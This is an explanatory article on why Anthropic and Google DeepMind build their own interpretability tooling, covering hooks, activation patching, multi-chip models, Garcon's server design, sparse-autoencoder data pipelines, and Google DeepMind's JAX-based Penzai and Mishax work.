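# Why frontier AI labs build their own interpretability tools instead of adopting open libraries

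## What interpretability software does and who makes it

Interpretability software lets researchers read and change the values that a neural network computes while it runs. Most of its users work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers at companies and universities often work on this together. For example, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, has coauthors from the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from Harvard and MIT.

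Open interpretability libraries such as TransformerLens and nnsight work on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built their own tools. These labs also train frontier models, the most capable of their time, and usually keep those models' parameters and design secret. Four reasons could explain why they build their own tools: the size of their models, their unpublished architectures, security, and the programming framework a lab already uses.

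### Inside a forward pass

A language model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score to every token that could come next. One run from input tokens to output scores is a forward pass, and any value the model computes on the way is an activation. In a transformer, the usual design for such models, each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block, which works on one token at a time. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the equations. Leaving out some scaling steps, if x is a token's vector as it enters a layer, the layer computes:

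```
x_mid = x + Attention(x, vectors of earlier tokens)
x_out = x_mid + Feedforward(x_mid)
```

Both blocks add to the vector instead of replacing it, and this running total is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by one more matrix to get the scores.

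The feedforward block contains the neurons. It multiplies x_mid by a matrix W_in and applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, which gives the neurons' activations. A second matrix, W_out, has one row per neuron. The block multiplies each row by its neuron's activation and adds the results to get its output, so a neuron with an activation of zero contributes nothing.

### Four operations and one small example

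Researchers read a model's activations, for instance to find which texts activate a neuron most strongly. They also set an activation to zero to see what the output loses without it. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing can push a model into states it does not reach in normal use, so researchers often replace the activation with its average over many texts instead.

Researchers can also swap in the activation from another run, which is called activation patching. In the primer's example, a model reads "Paris is in" and the researcher saves the output of one feedforward block. The model then reads "Rome is in", the researcher puts the saved output in the same place, and the prediction changes from "Italy" to "France". This is evidence that the block carries information about the country. The fourth operation, steering, adds a vector to an activation during the run to change what the model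 writes.

All four need a hook, a function of the user's that runs at a chosen point in the forward pass. Take a toy model whose residual stream is two numbers wide and whose feedforward blocks have three neurons. (In large models the residual stream can be tens of thousands of numbers wide, typically with four times as many neurons per block.) In layer 5, for one token, the neurons have the activations 0.5, 3 and 0. This hook silences the second neuron:

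```
function silence(n):       # in:  n = [0.5, 3, 0]
    n[2] = 0               # neurons counted from 1
    return n               # out: n = [0.5, 0, 0]

before = run(model, text)
after  = run(model, text, hook at "layer 5 neurons" = silence)
effect = before - after    # change in the score of each next token
```

Suppose the rows of W_out are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Without the hook, the block adds 0.5 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 2) = (0.5, 6) to the residual stream. With the hook, it adds (0.5, 0). Every later layer computes from the altered stream, and the difference between the scores with and without the hook measures the neuron's effect on them for this text.

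The other operations change only the function body, which can store a copy of n and return it unchanged, return an n saved from another run, or return n plus a steering vector. In a 2024 progress update from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, János Kramár argues that being able to run an arbitrary function at each point is both necessary and sufficient for fully flexible instrumentation, meaning whatever one adds to model code to make its activations accessible. The function itself is trivial, but getting the right values to it at the right moment is hard in a model that spans dozens of chips.

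### Models that do not fit on one chip

In the common 16-bit format, each parameter takes up two bytes. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) point out in *NNsight and NDIF* that a model with 530 billion parameters therefore needs about a terabyte of memory just to load. That requires 14 graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 gigabytes each. Open-weight models have since grown much larger. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). Loading it would take 70 such GPUs at two bytes per parameter, or 18 if the parameters were compressed to half a byte each, before counting memory for the computation itself.

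Engineers deal with this by splitting the matrices. One method, tensor parallelism, divides each layer among several chips that work in parallel. In the toy model, chip A might hold the first neuron and chip B the other two. Chip A then computes (0.5, 0) and chip B computes (0, 6). These are partial sums, so the chips must exchange and add them to get (0.5, 6). *Sharded Matrices and How to Multiply Them*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the general rules for this step and for estimating how long it takes.

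A hook written for one chip can go wrong here without an error message. If it reads the block's output on chip A before the exchange, it gets (0.5, 0), which is not an activation of the whole model. `silence` also has to run on chip B, where the second neuron is now number one. When the model spans several machines, the software must also send the function to those machines and bring back the results. In *Garcon*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) say that Anthropic originally built its internal tool of that name because researchers were using notebooks and ordinary hooks for small models and saw no obvious way to do the same with a model too large for one machine.

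### What PyTorch and JAX let a user intercept

PyTorch and JAX are the two main frameworks for writing neural networks. PyTorch usually runs a model's operations one by one, from ordinary Python code that the programmer has divided into modules. A forward hook, registered with *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, receives a module's input and output after the module runs and can return a replacement for the output. This is close to the pseudocode above, but the hook does not receive values that are created and discarded inside a single module.

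JAX usually compiles a whole function first. It runs the Python code once with placeholders in place of numbers, records the mathematical operations, and turns the record into a program for the chip. Later calls run that program and skip the Python. In one example from *Just-in-time compilation*, a page in JAX's official documentation, compilation cut the time for a simple function on a million numbers from 5.67 to 0.66 milliseconds.

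In an example on the same page, a function appends its input to a Python list and then takes a logarithm, but the recorded program contains only the logarithm. A hook that saved activations this way would store a placeholder during the recording and nothing in later runs. Zeroing a neuron is easier because it is a mathematical operation that can be recorded, provided the hook is in place beforehand. To read values, JAX users typically have to return them from the function or use special callbacks that slow the program down. Changing the hook means compiling the program again.

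The frameworks differ in degree. PyTorch also has a compiler, and *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (Constable, 2023) describes its support for hooks as partial. Hooks that a user installs before compilation and then leaves alone should work, but by default the compiled model ignores later changes. Kramár notes that the JAX libraries Haiku and Flax, for their part, accept user functions at chosen points. JAX also removes some of the difficulty of working with split models. Its arrays behave as if they were whole, as *How To Scale Your Model* demonstrates, and the compiler adds the communication between chips. A framework can therefore make an outside library awkward or useless to a lab without making interpretability impossible.

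### Four cases that are easy to confuse

Garcon, which Anthropic built for its own closed models, is the clearest example of a lab making its own interpretability tool instead of adopting an open library. Anthropic published a description of it in December 2021 and offered to talk to other labs that wanted to build something similar, but did not release the code.

Penzai and Mishax also come from a frontier lab, Google DeepMind, but they are open source. Penzai (2024) is a JAX library for writing models as data structures that users can inspect and modify. Mishax, released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, contains software that Kramár's group first wrote for its own research. Labs that build their own tools do not necessarily keep them secret, so any explanation based on secrecy has to account for these releases. The releases do not show which tools Google DeepMind's staff use on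 its closed Gemini models.

Researchers outside the labs usually use a community tool on an open-weight model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, most of them at Northeastern University, demonstrate nnsight on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They set three neurons in one layer to 10, and the model completed "The truth is the" with "lie".

Lab staff also use community tools on open-weight models. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) presents a library for tracing which internal features lead to a given output. Three of the four authors list Anthropic as their affiliation, yet the library runs on TransformerLens by default, or optionally on nnsight, and the main example is Google's small open-weight model Gemma 2. Anthropic's researchers evidently know the open libraries and find them good enough for some work. But circuit-tracer is designed for models that fit on a single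 GPU and was tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters, so it is little evidence of what Anthropic runs on Claude, its frontier model.

The tools also differ in how they access a model's activations. Some reimplement the model by rewriting its forward pass in their own code, with hooks built in, and loading the original weights. Others wrap the model, leaving its original code in place and intercepting values as that code runs. TransformerLens long used reimplementation, but in April 2026, with version 3.0, it switched to wrapping the model code distributed by Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. According to *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), it switched because rewriting each new architecture took too much work and introduced bugs.

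| Tool | Maker | Openness | Framework | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcon | Anthropic | Closed; description published | Anthropic's own model code; hooks follow PyTorch's convention | Named hook points, which users reach through a server |
| Penzai | Google DeepMind | Open source | JAX | Reimplementation |
| Mishax | Google DeepMind | Open source | Designed with JAX in mind | Patches the original code when it loads |
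| TransformerLens | Community project | Open source | PyTorch | Reimplementation; wrapping since 3.0 |
| nnsight | Northeastern University and partners | Open source | PyTorch | Wrapping, on local or remote machines |
| circuit-tracer | Anthropic staff and fellows | Open source | PyTorch | Builds on TransformerLens or nnsight |
| Goodfire's SGLang fork | Goodfire, an interpretability company | Modified copy of an open-source engine | PyTorch | Changes inside the software that serves the model |

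Hanna and colleagues date TransformerLens to 2022, after Anthropic had described Garcon. Anthropic therefore could not have rejected TransformerLens when it built Garcon, so the question for Garcon is why a lab would keep such a tool once open ones had appeared.

### The four reasons and the evidence for them

One argument for building tools in-house is that frontier models run on so many chips that libraries designed for smaller models cannot handle them, or are too slow. Another is that an outside library needs code fitted to each model design, which nobody outside the lab can write for an unpublished one. Security could also matter, because a lab that guards its weights may not want outside code running next to them. A lab whose models and infrastructure depend on JAX, or on its own code, also cannot simply load a library made for PyTorch.

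No lab appears to have set out its reasons in full, so the evidence is indirect. The most direct evidence is in design documents, where engineers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind state what they wanted from their tools, though not always what they rejected. Anyone can check the arguments about architecture and framework by reading the open libraries' code to see what it requires of a model. Work by outsiders is the best test of the argument about scale. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes a system for trillion-parameter models built on SGLang, an open-source inference engine (software that runs a trained model for many requests at high speed). If such systems are fast enough, size alone does not force a lab to build from scratch. Security frameworks and regulations are relevant to whether outside code may run near the weights at all.

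It is plausible that labs rarely use outside libraries on frontier models, but this is an inference from what they choose to publish. A lab could run a private copy of an open library for years without anyone outside knowing.

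## Anthropic's account of its internal tool, Garcon

Elhage and colleagues published their description of Garcon as background to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which Anthropic released at the same time. They wanted one tool that would work on any model the company might train, whatever its size. Most of the document is about how researchers use Garcon and why its designers chose that interface. It contains no comparison with interpretability tools from outside the company.

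### How a researcher uses Garcon

The model runs on a server, while the researcher works in a notebook (an interactive page that mixes code with its results) or runs a script. To start a server, the researcher supplies a name and the path to a model in Anthropic's storage, and Garcon determines the model's configuration and the number of GPUs. Researchers can also start a server from inside a notebook. That server is named after the model's path, and running the same notebook code again reconnects to it instead of loading the model a second time. Servers started this way shut down after an hour without use.

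Once connected, the researcher can run forward passes. To read or change activations during a pass, they attach a function to a probe point, a named place in the model. For example, `layers.4.mlp.post_activation` holds the activations of the neurons in layer 4's feedforward block, also called a multilayer perceptron (`mlp`). The available probe points depend on the model's architecture and size.

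The attached function is a hook with one addition. Besides the activation, it receives a save context, an object on the server in which it can store data. If the function returns nothing, the model continues with the original activation. The `silence` hook for the toy model in the previous section would look roughly like this:

```
function silence(ctx, n):          # in: n = [0.5, 3, 0]
    ctx.old = n[2]                 # store 3 on the server
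    n[2] = 0
    return n                       # the model continues with [0.5, 0, 0]

scores = server.forward(text, hook at "layers.5.mlp.post_activation" = silence)
saved  = server.recordings()       # fetch the stored 3 in a separate step
```

Hooks also work in a backward pass, which computes how much a small change in each activation would change a quantity the researcher chooses. The researcher can also request the model's weights by names similar to those of the probe points.

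Researchers write these functions as needed, and Garcon sends them to the server with cloudpickle, a Python package that turns a function into bytes from which another computer can rebuild it. Anyone who can connect can therefore run any Python code on the server that holds the model's weights, which is convenient for research but creates a security risk. Each connection has its own stored data, so several people can share one server.

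### One process per GPU

The server runs one process on each GPU, and all the processes carry out the same request at the same time. One of them, rank 0, also handles communication outside the server. If a researcher sends `silence` to a model that occupies 16 GPUs in two machines, rank 0 receives the request and all 16 processes carry it out.

1. Rank 0 receives the request, including the function.
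2. Rank 0 broadcasts it to the other 15 processes.
3. All 16 processes run the forward pass together, and the function runs at the chosen probe point.
4. When the researcher asks for the stored value, the process that holds it passes it to rank 0, which returns it to the notebook.

The processes must run in lockstep because chips that share a layer need each other's partial sums. If one process missed a request, the others would wait for it indefinitely.

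The researcher does not have to know which machine holds layer 5, since Garcon moves the data to and from the right place. Elhage and colleagues do not explain what a hook receives when several chips share one layer, the case in which the toy hook failed. In their example, a function silences neuron 123 using the same number it would have on a single chip. This suggests that Garcon assembles the whole activation before passing it to the hook, although the example may assume a model small enough not to need this.

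Garcon took only about 1,000 lines of code and builds heavily on software that Anthropic already had for storing models, running them on many GPUs and passing data between processes. This weakens the simplest version of the argument from scale. Notebook hooks stopped working because the models were too large, but a lab that trains models across many machines has solved most of that problem before its interpretability team writes any code.

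It also makes building in-house look less wasteful. To adopt an outside library, Anthropic's engineers would have had to connect it to the same storage, model code and communication system, which could easily have taken another 1,000 lines. That figure is a guess, since nobody has published an estimate, but the integration work would be a reason to build in-house even if an open library were technically good enough.

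Elhage and colleagues call their implementation "very tied" to the details of Anthropic's model code and infrastructure. Outsiders without that code could have done little with the 1,000 lines, which was reason enough to leave them unpublished. Anthropic may also have wanted to keep them secret, but the document gives no sign of this. The ideas were easier to reuse, and Neel Nanda, a co-author, later drew on them for TransformerLens.

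### Why the hooks run on the server

Elhage and colleagues admit that the interface is somewhat unwieldy. A researcher has to create a hook, run the model and then fetch the result separately. It would be simpler to save every activation during the run and let people look them up afterwards. They decided against this because they wanted to capture only the data that a researcher requests, shrink it on the server before sending it, and keep running totals there across texts.

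They give no figures for a particular model, but an invented one is enough to show the difference. Let it have 100 layers, a residual stream 12,288 numbers wide, 49,152 neurons per layer and two bytes per value. For each token, the model then produces:

```
residual stream:  100 layers × 12,288 values × 2 bytes = 2,457,600 bytes ≈ 2.46 MB
neurons:          100 layers × 49,152 values × 2 bytes = 9,830,400 bytes ≈ 9.83 MB
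```

Saving the residual stream for a million tokens takes 2.46 terabytes, and saving the neurons' activations takes four times as much. A researcher might later want many other kinds of activation too.

Researchers often need only part of an activation or a summary of it, such as one token's vector from a long text or the length of each vector, which is a single number. In the invented model, keeping only the lengths cuts the data by a factor of 12,288, from 2.46 megabytes to 200 bytes per token. The server must run the researcher's own code to do this, because the designers cannot predict every summary that someone will want.

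Running totals save even more. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know which tokens activate each neuron most strongly, and they searched for these in what could be millions of texts. A hook can keep a top-10 list for every neuron and update it after each token:

```
function keep_top_10(ctx, n):
    for each neuron i:
        if n[i] > lowest activation in ctx.top[i]:
            replace that entry with (n[i], this token's position)
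    return nothing                 # leave the forward pass unchanged
```

An entry might take eight bytes, four for the activation and four for the token's position in the dataset. The lists for the whole model then take 100 × 49,152 × 10 × 8 bytes, or about 0.4 gigabytes, and they stay that size no matter how many texts the model processes.

| Data kept from the invented model | A million tokens | A billion tokens |
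|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, all layers | 2.46 TB | 2,460 TB |
| Activations of all neurons | 9.83 TB | 9,830 TB |
| Length of the residual stream vector, all layers | 0.2 GB | 200 GB |
| Top-10 list for every neuron | 0.4 GB | 0.4 GB |

Sending every neuron's activations for a million texts of 1,000 tokens each to a notebook would take about three months over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Elhage and colleagues say that returning full activations makes this kind of search orders of magnitude slower.

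The same arithmetic applies to anyone who studies a model of this size, and an open library could meet the same goals if it ran the user's code beside the model. nnsight, a later open library, can do that on remote machines. The three goals therefore explain Garcon's design, but not why Anthropic had to build the tool itself.

A design document is also limited as evidence. Elhage and colleagues discuss one option they rejected, saving everything, because it helps readers understand the interface. If someone at Anthropic has since tried TransformerLens or nnsight on Claude and given up, the company would not have that reason to publish the result.

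### Use for small models too

By December 2021 the interpretability team was using Garcon for essentially all its work, and other teams at Anthropic had started using it to explore models. Researchers used it even for models small enough to run in a notebook, where the original problem did not arise, because they liked having the same interface for every model and it saved time. Loading even a mid-sized model onto a GPU can be slow, and a server that is already running avoids this step. Elhage and colleagues measure this as the "time to first plot", the wait before a new experiment produces something to look at.

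For simpler experiments on one text at a time, the team added a wrapper called easy_garcon, which had fewer features and required less typing. The team expected to build more wrappers as it learned what researchers needed. Convenience may have done as much to keep Garcon in use as scale, the original reason for building it. By the time open libraries appeared, replacing Garcon would have meant changing the habits of several teams and rewriting whatever they had built on it.

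### From top-10 lists to 100 terabytes

Garcon's designers tried to avoid moving activations in bulk, but by 2024 the interpretability team was collecting terabytes of them because its method had changed. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. To address this, the team used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Anthropic called superposition the main obstacle to interpreting language models in an April 2024 job advert, *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, and judged that it had become mostly an engineering problem.

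Anthropic described some of this engineering in a 2024 post on the challenges of scaling interpretability. According to a summary in *Enterprise AI Analysis*, by the consultancy OwnYourAI.com, the team had to shuffle 100 terabytes of activations to train its SAEs. The consultancy sells similar data pipelines and has an interest in making the task sound hard, but the amount is plausible. Even if a team saved only the residual stream after one layer of the invented model, the data would reach 100 terabytes in about four billion tokens.

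The shuffling is necessary because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar activations, and an SAE should not learn from their order. The 100-terabyte dataset is too much to fit in one machine's memory, so the team at first read all of it once for each chunk of shuffled output, which eventually took days. With one-terabyte chunks, for example, the machines would read the dataset 100 times, or 10,000 terabytes in total.

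The team then switched to shuffling the data in several passes. A simple version splits the data randomly into 100 piles, then shuffles each pile in memory. This reads the data only twice, for a total of 200 terabytes, and many machines can work on different piles at once.

Anthropic's researchers describe the same problem in a recorded discussion, according to notes by Strad, a blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum. They often have to choose between quick code for a single experiment and careful code that will last. In this case, they kept their old shuffling method until it was delaying too many experiments, and then designed a new one.

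Strad also notes that the SAEs became too large for a single GPU. An SAE has one large matrix that turns an activation into features and another that turns the features back into an activation. With ten million features, each matrix for the invented model would have about 123 billion entries. At two bytes per entry, the two matrices would take up about 490 gigabytes, more than six 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. The researchers had to work out how to split the SAE across several GPUs, much as engineers do with the language model itself.

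To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts that activate it most. This is the same top-10 search, but for millions of features and, in the consultancy's account, 100 million pieces of data. The team split the data among machines and combined their results in several rounds. In an older copy of its advert, Anthropic says its results on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model that customers used, depended on both SAEs spread over many GPUs and tools for visualizing millions of features.

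Very little of this involves hooks. If Anthropic had used an open library to collect activations, it would still have had to store and shuffle them and train SAEs on them. The 2024 work better explains why the company hires infrastructure engineers for interpretability than why it has its own hook tool. Still, a team that maintains all the rest has little to gain from relying on outsiders for one small part.

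### What Anthropic was hiring for in 2026

Anthropic posted a new version of the advert on 7 March 2026. In it, Anthropic still gives building Garcon as an example of the work, and describes Garcon as a tool for instrumenting language models and extracting their activations. The name and purpose have stayed the same for more than four years, though the code may well have changed completely, given how much the models have.

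The rest of the advert indicates how the work has grown. Engineers collect and shuffle petabytes of activations and train SAEs and related models on thousands of chips. One example project is a system that steers models at scale for safety research. Anthropic compares it to Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which the company used a feature to change how Claude behaved. Anthropic also points applicants to the 2024 engineering post as directly relevant to the job.

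The interpretability team runs what Anthropic calls a "customized inference stack", its own version of the software that runs trained models. Researchers use it every day to edit activations in the middle of a forward pass. The word "customized" suggests that the team started from existing software, but Anthropic does not specify whether this was the system that serves Claude to customers, an open-source engine or a mixture. The stack therefore quite possibly includes open-source code already, even if it includes no open interpretability library. Anthropic does not ask for experience with such a library in any of the adverts, although it names PyTorch in several.

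Anthropic now applies interpretability in safety audits of frontier models, which adds deadline pressure. It wants engineers who can make the methods reliable enough to finish on time, and it acknowledges that engineering and infrastructure have become a bottleneck for the research. A scheduled audit needs tools that work on a new model as soon as the audit begins. Garcon already had an advantage here because a researcher needed only the path to a model to use it. Anthropic's staff could privately adapt an open library to each unpublished design, but they would then have to maintain that version as an internal tool.

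Another Anthropic advert, *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability*, from around August 2026, gives security much more prominence. The person hired would be an early member of a new infrastructure effort within the interpretability team. Their tasks would include building a hardened environment in which researchers can experiment directly on the weights of frontier models, controlling access to data, managing petabytes of it, and allocating computing capacity. The advert does not mention Garcon, but it is for a different job, so the omission is not evidence that Anthropic has dropped the tool.

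Anthropic wants this environment to be secure by default without making research slower or less flexible. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues discussed flexibility and speed at length but did not discuss security. The new attention to security may reflect more valuable models, a larger team or a different kind of document. Security can hardly be the documented reason for building Garcon, though it could be a reason for keeping outside code away from its successors.

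### A growing mix of chips

In 2021 a Garcon server ran on GPUs. Claude now runs on several kinds of chip, which affects how useful a library written for one framework would be. Semafor reported in March 2025 that Anthropic had trained earlier versions of Claude on Nvidia's GPUs and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). By October 2025 Anthropic was describing a three-platform strategy, with Amazon's Trainium chips as the third. In April 2026 it confirmed that it trains and runs Claude on all three and matches each workload to the chips that suit it best (Anthropic, 2026).

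Anthropic reported in 2026 that it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. In July, the company arranged to buy GPU capacity from Nvidia's competitor AMD, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). A few weeks later, it revealed plans for its own chip (SiliconANGLE, *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip*, 2026). Liang (2026), in *Anthropic's multi-platform AI strategy pressures Nvidia pricing power*, treats this variety of hardware as a threat to what Nvidia can charge.

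PyTorch libraries such as TransformerLens and nnsight would face a serious obstacle if interpretability researchers had to run experiments on every platform Claude runs on. They may not have to, because they could keep a copy of each model on Nvidia GPUs and do all their experiments there. Anthropic has not disclosed which chips its interpretability servers use.

In January 2026, Anthropic's online adverts for interpretability engineers listed experience with "GPUs or Pytorch" as useful. By March, Anthropic had changed this to PyTorch on GPUs or JAX on TPUs. The change is only weak evidence that the team works in both frameworks, because employers often list transferable skills as well as the tools a job involves. If the team does use both, a library made for PyTorch would cover only part of its work, and Anthropic would have to build or find something else for the rest.

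## Google DeepMind's accounts of Penzai and Mishax

Google DeepMind's choice of framework is clearer than Anthropic's. In the GDM Mech Interp Team's April 2024 progress update, János Kramár calls JAX the company's main machine learning library. TransformerLens and nnsight are made for PyTorch, so the team faced framework lock-in. Once a lab's models, code and staff depend on one framework, even good tools made for another take a lot of work to use.

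Kramár's write-up and the paper on Penzai describe two alternatives to converting the team's models to PyTorch or writing a JAX version of an open library. They also show that part of the difficulty had little to do with JAX.

### Why ordinary hooks fit badly with JAX

In PyTorch libraries, attaching a hook usually changes the model object. TransformerLens, for example, adds small modules to the model, each of which passes its input through unchanged until the user attaches a function to it. Functions attached by hand stay until the user removes them, and TransformerLens' *The Hook System* warns that forgotten hooks carry over into later runs. The same text can therefore produce different scores depending on what the researcher did earlier in the notebook.

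JAX requires pure functions for compilation and for computing gradients. A pure function computes its output only from its inputs and changes nothing outside itself. The *Stateful computations* page of JAX's documentation includes the example of a counter that adds one to a stored number each time it runs. Three ordinary calls return 1, 2 and 3, but three compiled calls return 1, 1 and 1 because calls after the first skip the Python code.

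Reading stored values also causes errors. In an example from JAX's *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)*, a function adds a global variable to its input. The compiled version keeps adding the variable's first value even after the user changes it.

A hook stored on the model would behave like that variable. Suppose a researcher compiles and runs the toy model from the first section, attaches `silence` and runs the same text again. JAX reuses the program it recorded before the hook existed, so the block still adds (0.5, 6) to the residual stream instead of (0.5, 0). The measured effect is zero and JAX raises no error, so the researcher may conclude that the neuron does nothing. With a longer text, JAX would have to compile again and the hook would work.

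The standard remedy is to make the stored value an input and an output. The counter takes its current number as an argument and returns the new one. For interpretability, every saved activation has to be returned from deep inside a layer through all the functions that called it. In *Penzai + Treescope*, Johnson (2024) writes that this kind of analysis has historically been more complicated in JAX because hooks rely on global state.

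JAX has since added mutable arrays called Refs. Code inside a compiled function can write an activation to a Ref for the user to read after the run. That removes some of the work, but the official guide, JAX's *Ref*, lists several restrictions. For instance, a function that writes to an outside Ref cannot also use checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing activations during the backward pass. A Ref also holds numbers, not functions, so switching hooks still requires recompiling.

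### Four goals, and a first attempt with Harvest

Kramár lists four goals for the team's own instrumentation. The first is flexibility. Researchers should be able to change activations freely and take gradients between any two points in the model, in code that reads like normal Python. The second is nimbleness, which means instrumenting a codebase without adding anything to its main version or keeping a separate copy. The third is compilation fast enough not to interrupt exploratory work. The fourth is scalability, which means researchers should still be able to use batches as large and texts as long as the model could handle without instrumentation.

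The team used Harvest, part of a JAX library called Oryx, to read and replace activations. A programmer marks a value in the model code with a name. Harvest then turns the forward pass into a new function that takes replacement values as an extra input and returns the marked values as an extra output. This is the same solution as for the counter, except that Harvest adds the extra input and output automatically.

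By itself, Harvest replaces a whole activation array, which covers every token in the text. A researcher could not set the block's output to zero for token 17 and leave the other tokens alone. The team solved this with masked injection, which marks two more arrays: one for the new values and one for where to use them. For the toy model's three neurons, it works like this:

```
model_value    = [0.5, 3, 0]
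injected_value = [0, 0, 0]
mask           = [false, true, false]      # false everywhere by default
new_value      = where mask is true, take injected_value;
                 elsewhere, keep model_value
               = [0.5, 0, 0]
```

If the mask is an input to the compiled function, the researcher can also choose a different neuron without recompiling. Kramár considers masked injection good enough for most daily work.

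Its weakness is that the new value must be known before the run begins. To double the second neuron's activation, a researcher has to run the model once to read the 3 and again to inject a 6. Changes that depend on earlier changes can take many more runs. For example, researchers sometimes replace the activations at every layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, to see how much worse the model performs. The right replacement at layer 2 depends on the replacement at layer 1, so this takes one forward pass per layer, or 100 passes for a model with 100 layers.

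### Turning the forward pass into a loop

A function that runs at each marked point avoids the extra passes. Garcon and TransformerLens work this way, but Kramár finds it clunkier than necessary. What researchers are really doing is going through the activations in order, changing some of them, and collecting a result at the end. The natural way to write that in Python is a loop:

```
for layer, name, value in forward_pass(model, text):
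    if layer == 5 and name == "neurons":
        continue the pass with value, but entry 2 set to 0
```

With a loop, the researcher can keep the value from layer 3 in an ordinary variable and use it at layer 5. Separate hook functions would have to share it through some stored object.

Such a loop is hard to build in Python. The forward pass calls a function for each layer, which calls another for the feedforward block, and so on. The loop has to pause the innermost function and later resume it. Python's generators can pause, but every function in the chain would have to become a generator, which means rewriting much of the model and breaking assumptions in JAX and its neural network libraries. The forward pass could instead run in a separate thread and pass values back and forth, but JAX is not meant for this.

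The team's solution was greenlet, a Python library that can pause a function at any call depth and return control to the caller, in one thread and in a predictable order.

1. The loop starts the forward pass inside a greenlet.
2. At a marked point, the forward pass hands over the activation and pauses.
3. The body of the loop changes the activation or leaves it alone.
4. The loop hands the result back, and the forward pass continues to the next marked point.

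This works with compilation because all of it can happen while JAX records the function, so the researcher's changes become part of the compiled program. The activations in the loop are then placeholders rather than numbers, and JAX raises an error if the researcher tries to keep one for use outside. The researcher can get actual values by returning them from the compiled function or by using Harvest. Gradients also work, because JAX can differentiate the whole loop at once.

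Kramár acknowledges that jumping in and out of functions can be dangerous. The JAX libraries Haiku and Flax keep some global state while a model runs, so if a researcher alternates between two forward passes in separate greenlets, the passes can interfere with each other and cause mysterious errors. The team therefore wrote a wrapper that prevents this interleaving and hides greenlet's awkward syntax.

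### Changing model code without forking it

Both Harvest and the loop need a mark at every point of interest in the model code, which people outside the interpretability team maintain. The marks do almost nothing when unused, but they would be scattered throughout the code, and Kramár writes that the maintainers "may need convincing". An interpretability team inside a lab can thus have much the same problem as an outsider, since it can read and run the model code but does not decide what goes into it.

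The team could instead fork the code, which means copying it and adding the marks to the copy. Suppose the team marks 20 lines and the model's engineers make 50 changes a week. After a month, the copy is about 200 changes behind. Someone has to merge these changes, resolve any that affect the marked lines, and check that the copy still gives the same scores as the original. If nobody does, the copy may fail to load the newest model, or it may load the model but compute something slightly different, so that researchers study a model nobody else uses. A branch, which is a parallel version within the same repository, needs about the same maintenance.

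Kramár's team chose to keep a list of patches, each consisting of a piece of original code and its replacement:

```
original:     x_residual += x_mlp_out
replacement:  x_residual += mark(x_mlp_out, "x_mlp_out_" + layer)
```

The software finds the original code in the abstract syntax tree, a structured form that Python builds from source text before running it. The tree omits spacing and comments, so changing them cannot break a patch. The software replaces the code in memory, either temporarily or when Python first loads the module, and leaves the source files unchanged. Python's debugger still works on the patched code.

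In the invented example, the team can now ignore most of the 200 changes. If an engineer renames `x_mlp_out`, the patch no longer matches and someone has to update it. A change that alters the line's meaning but not its text is more dangerous. If an engineer started scaling `x_mlp_out` one line earlier, the patch would record a different quantity without raising an error. Kramár recommends thorough tests for this reason. The interpretability team should run them itself, so that the model's engineers never see a test fail because of a broken patch.

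Kramár believes that everything in the write-up except the work on stacked layers may suit PyTorch as well as JAX. PyTorch users need it less, except for values that module hooks do not reach. The apparent lock-in to a framework is therefore partly dependence on one codebase, a problem that a PyTorch lab could also have.

### Compiling a stack of identical layers

JAX compiles a program for arrays of fixed sizes. Interpretability researchers constantly change the prompt length, the batch size or the activations they request, and each change can require recompiling.

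If a programmer runs a model's 100 layers in an ordinary Python loop, JAX records each layer separately and compiles one very long program. JAX also has a special loop called scan, which, according to its documentation, becomes a single operation in the compiled program and so reduces compile time. At each step, scan passes one set of values to the next layer and can also save other values, which it returns in a stack at the end.

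Harvest can save activations in that stack, but the compiled program then collects them from every layer, even if the researcher wants only layer 5. The invented model from the previous section has 100 layers with 49,152 neurons in each. For a batch of 100 texts of 1,000 tokens each, the neurons' activations occupy 9.83 gigabytes for one layer and 983 gigabytes for the full stack, which is more than twelve 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. An experiment that worked with slow compilation could therefore become impossible on the same hardware.

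The team moved the saved activation into the values that pass from layer to layer:

```
saved = zeros
for each layer, in one compiled loop:
    n = activations of this layer's neurons
    if this is layer 5:
        saved = n
return saved
```

In preliminary benchmarks, this made compilation several times faster for medium-sized models such as Pythia 12B, an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters. The models ran at about the same speed as before. Kramár gives no exact times. The team submitted the change to Harvest's developers instead of keeping it in its own library.

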